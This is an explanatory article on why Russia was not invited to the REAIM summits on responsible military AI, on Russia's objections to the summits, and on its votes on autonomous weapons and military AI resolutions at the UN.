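# Russia's exclusion from the REAIM military AI summits and its response

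## What are the REAIM summits, and why was Russia not invited?

The Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits are intergovernmental meetings on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in February 2023, and governments met again in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The organisers did not invite Russia to the first two summits, which news agencies attributed to its invasion of Ukraine. Russia calls the summits non-inclusive and wants United Nations bodies to deal with the subject.

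### Who runs the summits and who attends

The plan for a summit predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In a letter to parliament in January 2023, the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, traced it to a parliamentary motion of April 2019. Their letter, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the lower house's file on international security, set out two aims: to get a clearer picture of why armed forces need AI and what they can do with it, and to start work on frameworks that as many parties as possible would share. South Korea had agreed to co-host.

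The ministers argued that companies, universities and civil society groups had to take part in the summits alongside governments, because most AI development takes place in the civilian sector. The first summit therefore had both public and closed sessions. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published a month later, described about 25 public panels over two days and a closed meeting of state representatives, many of them ministers, on the second day.

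### What an endorsement commits a state to

Each summit has produced a legally non-binding outcome document that countries may endorse: the Call to Action in 2023, the Blueprint for Action in 2024 and Pathways to Action in 2026.

The first, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), is very mild. Most of its 25 paragraphs begin with verbs such as "recognise", "invite" and "welcome". The firmest promise is that endorsers "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use military AI. They also commit to continuing the discussion "in a multi-stakeholder and inclusive manner", and invite one another to write national strategies and exchange good practices. The text bans no weapons and provides for no inspections. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, thought it let states develop what they liked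 so long as they called it responsible, and asked "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" in Sterling's Reuters report, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023).

The Blueprint is more specific. Its 20 clauses include the need to keep AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, and to maintain human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. It has no penalties either. The 2026 text (REAIM, 2026) builds on both predecessors and emphasizes capacity-building, meaning help for states that lack the expertise to write their own policies.

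So a state that stays outside avoids no legal duty, but it gives up influence over the wording. In June 2023, the Dutch ministers told parliament in a second letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023) that the Call resulted from a year and a half of consultations with a group of countries from all regions.

### The CCW and the First Committee

The summits began alongside older talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been discussing these weapons since 2014, as the news site Rappler noted before the first summit. The CCW is a treaty with 128 parties, including Russia, and its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons.

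The CCW parties hold these talks in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. The group decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

The First Committee is the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. All UN member states sit on it. It decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions are only recommendations.

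Hoekstra said before the first summit that it would not replace the CCW debate. In a June 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the ministers wrote that REAIM offers no alternative platform for formal talks or decisions on autonomous weapons. REAIM is broader than the GGE's mandate because it covers data analysis, decision support and intelligence work as well as weapons.

### The Hague, February 2023

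About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries came to The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, and 80 states, not including Russia, sent delegations. Six days before the opening, AFP wrote in a preview, *Killer AI?* (2023), that Russia "has not been invited over the invasion of Ukraine". It repeated the sentence on the opening day in *Dutch forum takes aim at 'worrying' AI uses in war* (2023). Sterling wrote that the organisers did not invite Russia "following its 2022 invasion", and Rappler wrote that this was "because of the conflict in Ukraine".

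These explanations are all in the reporters' own words, and none of the reports quotes an organiser on the reason or attributes it to one. By contrast, AFP attributed the explanation for China's invitation to Dutch officials, who said they had invited it as a key player in technology and AI. The explanation for Russia's exclusion may well have come from the Dutch side too, since Hoekstra had briefed a small group of journalists on the day the preview appeared, but that is a guess.

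Neither of the Dutch government's letters to parliament, one sent before the summit and one after, mentions that Russia was not invited or explains why. In *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit*, the official text of his opening address, Hoekstra (2023) first pointed to the drones and cyberattacks in Ukraine as evidence that new technology was already affecting war. He then accused Russia of breaking international humanitarian law "in the most gruesome way". This law limits how wars are fought and includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. He immediately turned to the need to strengthen the international legal order and keep it from breaking down.

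Hoekstra did not link that passage to the guest list himself, but it suggests a possible reason for Russia's exclusion. The meeting was meant to tie military AI to the laws of war, and the host accused Russia of breaking them. Technological or military weight cannot have been the only test. Russia would have had a fair claim to an invitation on that ground, since it was a permanent member of the UN Security Council and was using drones and cyberattacks in a war.

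Ukraine did not attend either, and Sterling gives no reason for its absence. Rappler reported that the war between the two countries would be a major topic at the summit.

### Who endorsed the Call to Action

Sources differ on the number of endorsements in 2023. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) spoke of "more than 60 countries", as did Reuters. Four months later, the Dutch ministers told parliament "more than 50". Some online encyclopedia entries give the number as 60 and include Russia.

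The Government of the Netherlands (2023) published a list of 57 endorsers, including Palestine, and Just Security arrived at the same total. The list includes China and the United States but not Russia or Ukraine. Hoekstra gave a higher figure in the last hours of the summit, but no list supports it, so 57 is the better figure.

That left Russia as the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the Call. India, Brazil, South Africa and Israel did not endorse it either, but they attended the summit and made that choice there. Although Russia was not invited to the summit, it could in principle still have endorsed the Call, because the last paragraph invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, with no exception.

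China gave its endorsement, but its representative, Jian Tan, told the summit that countries should work through the United Nations, as Russia also says.

### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. In August, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had briefed diplomats from around 90 countries on the preparations. The ministry's announcement, *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024), described the summit as open to governments, industry, academia and civil society, and gave a registration website.

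The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) reported that Russia was not invited "for the second consecutive time amid international condemnation of its invasion of Ukraine". Other reports stated the cause more directly. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) said Russia was not invited "due to its invasion of Ukraine", and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) also gave the invasion as the reason.

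The explanation for Russia's exclusion again comes from press reports. Neither the August announcement nor the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the results, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), mentions Russia. Several newsrooms gave the explanation at both summits, and there is little reason to doubt it. But neither the Dutch nor the South Korean government included it in its published account of the summit it hosted, so the evidence does not support attributing it to the organisers.

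*Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive*, an item in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, mistakenly counts Russia among the participating countries that refused to back the Blueprint. AFP, DW and The Korea Times all report that Russia was not invited, so it did not take part and had nothing to refuse.

Ukraine, which did not attend the summit in The Hague, came to Seoul and endorsed the Blueprint, as did 60 other states. More than 90 states had representatives at the ministerial roundtable. Some coverage gives a figure of 96 countries, which comes from the ministry's count of all 1,952 participants. Reuters reported that roughly 30 governments sent a representative but did not endorse the Blueprint. Among these, Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* singled out China, which had endorsed the Call the year before.

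China sent a government delegation and joined the ministerial discussion but declined to sign, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald article carried by Daum. Its embassy did not immediately answer AFP's request for an explanation. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) suggested that Beijing did not want to slow its own military use of AI and that it prefers UN-led frameworks to ones it sees as Western. India and Israel also attended without signing.

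Responding to the refusals, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments had to be realistic and that "we will never have the whole world on board". He was referring to states that had attended the Seoul summit and declined, not to Russia, which had not been invited.

### A Coruña, February 2026

Russia's non-invitation to the summits in The Hague and Seoul is well documented, but no available source settles whether Spain invited it to the third, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQS*, a page for prospective participants, says that ministerial delegations from 160 countries were invited through their foreign and defence ministries. Companies, civil society groups and think tanks "from the invited countries" were also expected. The ministry does not name the 160 countries. The UN has 193 member states, so more than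 30 were not invited, and Russia may or may not be among them.

The Dutch, at least, had not softened towards Russia. The Netherlands was again a co-host, and Brekelmans (2026) opened his speech, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, with Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025 on Russian strategic bombers. He said Ukraine had smuggled 117 drones into Russia and had used AI to train them to recognise the aircraft. He called the result "a devastating blow to Russia's bomber fleet" and presented it as an example of what AI in war now looks like. He then turned to the risks of misidentified targets, blurred accountability and escalation beyond human control. He did not mention whether Russia had been invited.

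Brekelmans also told the delegates that REAIM was "growing stronger", and he credited it with leading to the first General Assembly resolutions on military AI, in 2024 and 2025. But only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed Pathways to Action at the close, and the United States and China both declined.

More states joined afterwards. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states, including Ukraine, 16 fewer than endorsed the Blueprint. It omits 24 of the 57 states on the 2023 Dutch list of endorsers of the Call to Action. The missing states include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia and are not seen as sympathetic to Moscow.

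Russia's absence from the endorsements stood out less with each summit, as fewer permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed the text. Four of the five did so in The Hague, three in Seoul after China dropped out, and only France and the United Kingdom in A Coruña.

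## What does Russia object to in the summits?

Russia objects to how the summits work and to the idea of "responsible" military AI that they promote. An invitation might have eased the first objection, but it would not have settled the second.

Russia's reaction at the time of the first two summits is hard to trace. The earliest full criticism found is the Russian Federation's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting states' views on military AI under General Assembly resolution 79/239. Russia may well have complained sooner. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a disarmament group's record of the session, lists a Russian explanation of vote on the draft of that resolution, given two months after the Seoul summit. But Russia did not mention the summits in its submission on autonomous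 weapons for a UN report of July 2024, or when it explained its vote against a resolution on the same weapons that November (Russian Federation, 2024).

### A closed Western club?

In its 2025 submission, Russia called the summits "non-inclusive" and "destructive" and said that a group of Western states organises them. It objected that narrow formats leave out most UN members and the major developers of AI weapons, including Russia. It also argued that the summits divide efforts that belong in existing UN bodies, and that their documents cannot serve as a basis for further work. It did not mention that the hosts had not invited it, or the war that news agencies gave as the reason.

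The Western label fits poorly because South Korea, Singapore and Kenya have been among the hosts. South Korea is an American ally, and the Dutch have been central throughout, but Western states have not run the summits on their own.

Russia's claim about attendance is closer to the truth, though exaggerated. Roughly half of the UN's members, or somewhat more, were absent from each summit, while Russia's 2025 submission said the "vast majority" were. Vorontsov (2026), in *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, a speech to the UN Disarmament Commission, complained only that a majority was missing. Russia is the only major developer that the hosts are known to have kept out.

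The low number of endorsements gives Russia a better argument. No outcome document has been endorsed by even a third of the UN's members, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the latest one, so these texts are hard to present as a world standard. But the American refusal also weakens the claim that the summits are a Western club.

Russia's position on autonomous weapons helps clarify what it means by "inclusive". In November 2024, it voted against a General Assembly resolution whose supporters wanted informal talks in New York, and called inclusivity a "pretext" for opening a parallel track with new participants. It preferred the smaller GGE and pointed out that states outside the CCW can attend that group too. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes the General Assembly's process on military AI as more inclusive for states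 than REAIM, which supports Russia's comparison, but Russia also voted against the resolutions behind that process.

The number of participating states therefore cannot be Russia's main concern. In a June working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) asked for a dialogue between governments, based on "consensus and inclusivity", in which companies and civil society groups would at most advise. Russia would have a seat and a veto in such a forum. REAIM would not have met these conditions even with Russia present, because it includes industry panels and uses voluntary endorsements.

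In one respect, though, the first summit was closer to Russia's model than its publicity suggested. Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), criticised the Call to Action because states drafted it without companies or non-governmental organisations.

### Ready-made standards and divided efforts

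Russia also suspects the organisers of planning to reach arrangements "behind closed doors" in a narrow circle and then ask the rest of the world for formal approval. Vorontsov (2025) made this accusation to the First Committee in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. He also complained of "biased conclusions" in reports from expert bodies, probably meaning the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert panel linked to the summits.

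Part of this happened. The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the First Committee within two months of the Seoul summit, and their draft resolution used the summits' vocabulary of "responsible" AI. But its main request was for the Secretary-General to collect the views of all member states. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the Dutch representative called for an inclusive approach that considered as many positions as possible, and his South Korean colleague said the two countries wanted to bring many others into the dialogue. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the draft.

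Russia then used this consultation to file the submission in which it attacks the summits. REAIM's two founders had, in effect, given Russia the hearing it did not get in The Hague or Seoul. The experts did not dictate the next outcome document, Pathways to Action. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that it left out three of the commission's five core recommendations.

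The charge that the summits divide efforts is harder to judge. A separate track lets like-minded states agree on language first and bring it to the formal talks later. Zhdanova (2025), in *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*, warned the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) that certain European countries wanted principles of responsible use in order to predetermine the direction of the work in Geneva, where the GGE meets. This account of their motives is plausible.

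But the Geneva talks were already struggling before REAIM existed. Just Security wrote in 2023 that the GGE had not come much closer to a ban on autonomous weapons, although several states had pressed for one. Much of what REAIM covers also goes beyond autonomous weapons, and the Dutch and South Korean resolution asked for views specifically on those other areas. Russia replies that the GGE also discusses wider military uses of AI.

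### Who decides what is "responsible"?

Russia argued in 2025 that "responsible" application of AI, a concept it attributes to Western states, has no consensus behind it and rests on controversial criteria "unknown to international law". In its 2026 paper, Russia asked who decides whether a state's use of the technology is responsible, and by what criteria. It suspected the leading countries of writing rules that would leave them free to act while holding back development in "undesirable" countries.

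The Call to Action leaves this reasonable question unanswered because it appoints nobody to judge. Teeratanabodee found the text broad and ambiguous, and wanted it to treat logistics software differently from killer robots. Dorsey had made a similar complaint. But these critics wanted firmer commitments, while Russia currently opposes any new restrictions. The vagueness also makes Russia's own fear less plausible, since such a text can hardly hold back a rival's weapons programme.

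It can still be used to label a country's conduct irresponsible, however. In the same OSCE speech, Zhdanova rejected other governments' accusations that Russia was making "irresponsible" use of advanced military technology in Ukraine, then accused Ukraine of using drones for terrorism. Russia therefore had a practical reason to ask who decides what counts as responsible, since others were already applying the label to its conduct.

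Russia does not always object to the word "responsible". The Russian Mission to the UN has written approvingly of the "rules, norms and principles of responsible behaviour of States" in cyberspace. Expert groups from a limited number of countries drew up the first set, and a General Assembly resolution then enshrined it. Vorontsov finds roughly the same sequence unacceptable when it begins at a REAIM summit. But the UN ran the cyber expert groups and balanced their membership by region, and Russia later proposed a working group to let more states take part. If Russia accepts "responsible behaviour" as a standard for cyber operations, it cannot object to the term for AI only because older law does not contain it, and where the standard comes from seems to matter more.

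### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued in 2025 that international humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use AI, and it saw no convincing reason to add restrictions or adapt the law. Vorontsov listed what the law already prohibits, including indiscriminate attacks, disproportionate harm to civilians and a failure to take precautions. He also cited Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful.

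This criticism largely doesn't apply to REAIM, because the summits have made no new law. It applies better to a treaty on autonomous weapons, but even there it has a weakness. Article 36 does not tell states how to conduct a review or oblige them to share the result, so each government judges its own weapons. Russia itself pointed out the lack of such rules in 2026 and counted the flexibility as an advantage.

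In the same paper, Russia called a clear, common understanding of how the law works for military AI "a necessary precondition for the States to fulfill their obligations". It also said that international discussions had only just begun. If both are true, existing law is not yet working as it should. Russia would presumably answer that states should interpret the law together before they write more of it. That position is coherent, but the Call to Action also invites states to exchange good practices, and it demands no new treaty.

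Russia calls new rules premature partly because states have not agreed on what they would be regulating. It wants a definition that allows for future systems, does not rely on functions alone and does not limit technological progress. The lack of an agreed definition is a real difficulty, but the wording chosen would determine which weapons the rules cover. In its 2024 submission, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as a fully autonomous unmanned device, other than ordnance, that works "without any involvement of the operator". Zhdanova said in February 2025 that no working models of such weapons existed.

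A ban based on that definition would therefore not have covered any system that armies had at the time. Russia also opposes placing existing, highly automated systems in a special category for urgent restrictions. It wants states to settle the terms by consensus, which lets any government that prefers no rules keep the discussion from moving past definitions.

### What Russia accepts on human control

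Russia and the summits agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. In the 2025 submission, the Russian Federation said that a human is always responsible for a decision to use force. It said that the official who assigns an AI weapon's mission and orders its use is responsible for that use and should know how the weapon works. It also said that developers and manufacturers are responsible for their own decisions under international law. This position covers most of what the Call to Action promises on human responsibility.

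Russia says that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" should be able to change how a weapon operates, or deactivate it partly or completely. This commitment is looser than it first looks because, on a plain reading, the "or" means another automated system could intervene instead of a human.

Russia then leaves the forms of control to each state and adds that control need not be direct. Some of the eight methods it lists limit the weapon in action, for example by restricting the types of target or the length, area and scale of an operation. Others, such as testing, training and supervision of production, apply before the weapon reaches the battlefield. The list also includes supervision of the weapon's disposal. A state could rely mainly on methods applied outside combat and still claim human control by Russia's standard, with nobody watching the weapon during an attack. Russia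 mentions continuous monitoring by an operator with an emergency stop as one way to reduce risk, but does not require it.

Russia rejects the terms "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", along with "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", because it thinks they have no general relation to law and only politicise the discussion. But a word like "meaningful" lets other states question whether a government's control is good enough, while Russia's own formula leaves that judgement to the government itself. Russia also applies its legal objection selectively, since "increased reliability" comes first on its own list of control methods. It seems willing to let each state pursue reliability by its own standards, as long as no one else measures the result.

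### Would an invitation have changed Russia's view?

Exclusion from the summits probably did not change Russia's position on the substance. In its 2024 submission, Russia argued that existing law was enough, that "rules of behaviour" were premature and that states should choose their own forms of control. Its 2025 submission reused much of this wording and added the attack on the summits. Both texts came after Russia's exclusion from the summit in The Hague, so the order of events proves little, but the 2024 arguments do not depend on who attends a summit.

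Russia also opposed further discussion of responsible military use of new technologies in the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, where it takes part and can block consensus. Spain, which hosted the third REAIM summit a year later, put the subject on the agenda when it chaired the forum in February 2025. Zhdanova, acting head of the Russian delegation, replied that the subject had no relevance for the forum and that one discussion was enough. She said any attempt to bring it back would have "no chance of gaining consensus".

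The later refusals by China and the United States, both invited, support the same conclusion. But China's endorsement of the Call to Action is the best evidence against it, because it shows that a state can prefer the UN and still sign a mild text.

Russia also goes to meetings that it opposes. In April 2026, Vorontsov announced that Russia would join consultations on military AI in Geneva that June, although it had voted against the resolution that provided for them. He wanted them to cover the format of future talks, not their substance. If Russia had been invited to The Hague or Seoul, it might similarly have attended, objected and tried to narrow the agenda. It could then no longer have argued that others had written the texts without it, but it would still have been unlikely to endorse them, especially the more specific Blueprint.

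### The talks with China and the United States

Russia dislikes small formats but does not always refuse them. On 11 November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. They planned a three-way summit for the following week, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen. Negotiators had reportedly dropped most discussion of the war in Ukraine and the denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula, and narrowed the agenda to areas where agreement looked possible. Because the report covers negotiations and not a result, it is evidence only of what Russia was willing to discuss.

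The reported talks among three governments are a much narrower format than summits of 80 or 90, and their subject overlaps with the Blueprint's clause on nuclear weapons. A year earlier, Russia and the United States had both opposed two First Committee resolutions that sought more scrutiny of military AI, especially in the nuclear field, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

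Russia could defend treating a mutual commitment differently from REAIM, because the commitment would cover the three powers' own arsenals, while Russia accuses REAIM of writing standards for everybody. The distinction is fair, but in 2025 Russia called it counterproductive to discuss military AI "in a narrow format" without most UN members, and it made no exception for nuclear powers. Russia appears to object less to small formats that include it.

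### Making norms without Russia

The case for going ahead without Russia usually comes up indirectly, in arguments about the consensus rule. Just Security noted in 2023 that, after the GGE's slow progress, the question arose whether talks on autonomous weapons should move to a forum where a single state cannot block decisions. The same reasoning favours REAIM, whose 57 first endorsers could agree on a written minimum because they did not need Russia's consent. Teeratanabodee found faults in the Call to Action but still thought a global dialogue of this kind essential.

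The case against excluding Russia starts from the endorsers' worry about Russian weapons. UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, a Ukrainian news report based on Reuters, says that Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in A Coruña, in which governments see the need for responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their opponents go on. "Russia and China are moving very fast," he said. He concluded that states needed to pursue both AI development and its responsible use. A text that Russia has not joined does not remove the dilemma, because each endorser still has to fear that Russia will take advantage of its restraint. The absence of Poland and the Baltic states from the 2026 list would fit this reasoning, though there may be other explanations.

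Russia's absence is also no longer the largest gap in participation. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, wrote after A Coruña that the United States and China, the global leaders in AI, appeared increasingly detached from the summits, at least for the moment. RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit, and argued that any further one would have to move beyond outcome documents. If the participants turned to practical work, such as sharing test methods or training officials, they would need Russia's agreement even less than they do for a declaration.

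## Where does Russia want military AI discussed, and how has it voted there?

Russia wants military AI discussed in bodies that decide by consensus, above all the GGE in Geneva. The General Assembly decides by majority, and Russia voted against six of its resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI between 2023 and 2025.

### Russia's three forums

In its 2025 submission to the Secretary-General, the Russian Federation called the GGE the "optimal forum", mainly because the group takes decisions by consensus and its task is to keep a "reasonable balance" between humanitarian concerns and the legitimate defence interests of states. Russia's delegate, Belousov, had given another reason in 2023, saying that all the key states researching autonomous weapons take part in the group (United Nations, *First Committee, 28th meeting*, 2023).

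Limits on autonomous weapons would most restrict the states that are developing them, and the consensus rule lets a few of those states block an agreement indefinitely, even if other states want one. A defender of the rule would say that a treaty without the main military powers would change little in war.

Russia's second choice is to discuss military AI under the existing treaties on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation, whose parties can examine how AI affects their existing obligations. Belarus made a related point in November 2025, when it complained that a general resolution on military AI did not account for the differences between fields such as conventional and chemical weapons.

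The third venue is the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all member states and makes recommendations by consensus. Russia wants it to discuss the aspects of military AI that no other venue considers, and says no venue should duplicate a discussion already under way elsewhere.

That condition could leave the Commission with little to do, because Russia also maintains that the GGE already looks at military AI well beyond autonomous weapons. If the GGE's coverage is narrower than Russia claims, states that want to discuss targeting software or decision support have a fair case for a new forum. Russia complains of fragmentation, but its own plan also spreads the subject over several venues. It would presumably answer that these venues already exist. The subject is now too broad for any single forum. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and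 security*, found AI on agendas across intergovernmental bodies inside and outside the UN in 2025.

### What Russia means by "the United Nations"

Russia calls for UN bodies to handle military AI, but it wants autonomous weapons discussed only in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2023 Belousov said that moving the subject to any other forum, "including the United Nations", would be counterproductive, and Russia used almost the same words a year later. More than 60 UN members have not joined the CCW, so they have no say in the GGE's decisions.

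Russia accepts UN forums for all member states when they work by consensus. On 6 November 2025, the First Committee approved, without a vote, the launch of a permanent UN mechanism on cybersecurity, which grew out of an earlier working group. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record, Cuba's delegate said that the UN had created the group "at the behest of Russia and other countries" and that the new mechanism would work by consensus. Later that morning, Russia voted against the resolution on military AI. Russia seems to care more about how a forum makes decisions than about whether it belongs to the UN.

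### The votes on autonomous weapons

Austria led resolution 78/241, the General Assembly's first on autonomous weapons. The First Committee approved it in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, as Computer Weekly reported. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

Russia voted against the draft. Belousov told the committee that it was meant to undermine the GGE, and that it focused on risks, human rights and ethics while ignoring the possibility that such weapons would make fewer errors than human operators. He also opposed any legally binding instrument on these weapons and any moratorium on developing them.

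The United States shared part of this view. Its delegate called the CCW "uniquely appropriate" for the subject, opposed a parallel process and thought it too early to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States still supported the resolution, because the report that the resolution requested from the Secretary-General could help the GGE.

Russia also opposed four individual paragraphs, including the seventh in the preamble. Iran objected to the same paragraph because it mentioned an event "that intentionally excludes certain member States from participation". Iran did not name the event, and Russia gave no separate reason for its vote. The description would fit the REAIM summit in The Hague, held that February without Russia. If Iran meant that summit, Russia's vote is a sign of opposition to REAIM that predates any of its known statements.

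The 2024 draft, L.77, provided for the talks in New York. The committee approved it by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, a report by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons. Russia voted against the text as a whole and against ten of its paragraphs. It saw no "added value" in the New York talks and feared they would make it harder for the GGE to bring positions closer together.

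It also pointed out that the draft used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems" inconsistently, which could cause legal uncertainty. The point was reasonable, since dropping "lethal" could widen the range of weapons under discussion.

After the New York consultations in May 2025, Russia said they had amounted to a limited number of states repeating well-known positions.

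Russia's loyalty to the GGE explains its next vote less well, because the 2025 resolution, draft L.41, supported the GGE's existing work. It called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument that the GGE was already developing, "with a view to future negotiations", though it also encouraged further exchanges among states. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the committee approved it by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the six opponents as Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus, North Korea and Burundi.

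China abstained, and Russia could have done the same if its only concern had been to keep the talks in Geneva. Russia probably objected more to the prospect of negotiations, since it had rejected any binding instrument two years earlier.

The resolution came back in October 2026, and 163 states supported it (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Russia's vote is unconfirmed, but a change would be surprising after it voted against the resolution three times in three years.

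### The votes on military AI

Only Russia and North Korea voted in committee against resolution 79/239, the 2024 Dutch and South Korean text on military AI. The United States voted for it. In 2025 the same sponsors proposed what became resolution 80/58, which mainly added a three-day informal exchange of views in Geneva. The Dutch delegate described a "step by step approach" and said the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint. The committee approved the draft by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the official UN voting list. Klare gave the number in favour as 166, but the official list is the better source. The plenary adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions. In 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea in voting against.

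Russia and the United States cast the same vote for nearly opposite reasons. The American delegate said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries. Russia wanted to keep discussion of military AI in existing multilateral forums and proposed holding it in the Disarmament Commission.

Russia repeated its usual complaint about "responsible" use and called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks of AI. It also opposed applying human rights law to military AI and letting companies, academics and civil society groups take part in the discussion. It thought the Geneva exchange had "questionable added value" because the Disarmament Commission could hold a similar one at no additional cost. It also complained that the draft left unclear the role of observers, the status of the final report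 and how states would approve it.

Cost is very unlikely to have decided Russia's position. The UN secretariat estimated that the Geneva exchange would cost a total of $77,600. It estimated almost $1 million for 2026 alone for the cyber mechanism that the committee had approved earlier that morning, and Russia let that text pass without a vote. The comparison is imperfect because the mechanism replaced a working group that had finished its work, while Russia saw the Geneva exchange as a duplicate.

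The complaint about the report has more merit. The resolution asked the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to write a factual summary for the First Committee, so states would have no negotiated text to approve. Russia therefore could not block the summary, although this arrangement also spared it from being outvoted on conclusions.

Russia said it would oppose eight individual paragraphs and abstain on seven others. It abstained on the two it had criticised for promoting non-inclusive formats, "first and foremost" the REAIM summits, so nobody voted against either. Russia cast the only vote against the opening paragraph, which referred to the previous year's resolution. It also opposed the paragraphs on "responsible" use and the Geneva exchange, so these seem to have mattered more to it than a mention of the summits.

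Mexico, India and Belarus shared several of Russia's objections but did not vote against the resolution. Mexico disliked the repeated phrase "responsible use" because member states had not agreed on what it meant, and it was uneasy about recognising talks among small groups of like-minded countries. India said that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that it accepted no human rights obligations there. Both abstained on the paragraphs they objected to but voted for the resolution as a whole. Belarus, which named the GGE and the Disarmament Commission as the right forums, abstained on the whole text.

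### AI in nuclear command systems

Mexico introduced a separate resolution in 2025 on the risks of using AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. The full Assembly approved it by 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions.

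Russia voted against the draft in the plenary. Its usual objections to new forums and extra costs do not explain the vote, because Mexico had told the committee that the draft created no new process and had no budgetary implications (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

The United States, the United Kingdom and France also voted against, although all three had endorsed REAIM's Blueprint, which includes a clause on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia's vote on this subject is therefore weak evidence of its attitude to REAIM. The three may have objected to the link to total elimination, or to the word "demanded" in place of a voluntary commitment.

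### The Disarmament Commission and the Geneva exchange

The Geneva exchange had a wider mandate than the talks about format that Vorontsov had called for at the Disarmament Commission in April 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, quotes the mandate as covering opportunities and challenges, "existing and emerging normative proposals" and next steps.

The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) called it the first such gathering under UN auspices. Experts described how armed forces use AI to find targets and recommend actions to commanders. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement, which could lead to unintended escalation and needless civilian deaths.

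One session covered possible responses, from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and voluntary pledges. Klare reports that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". The United States did not attend.

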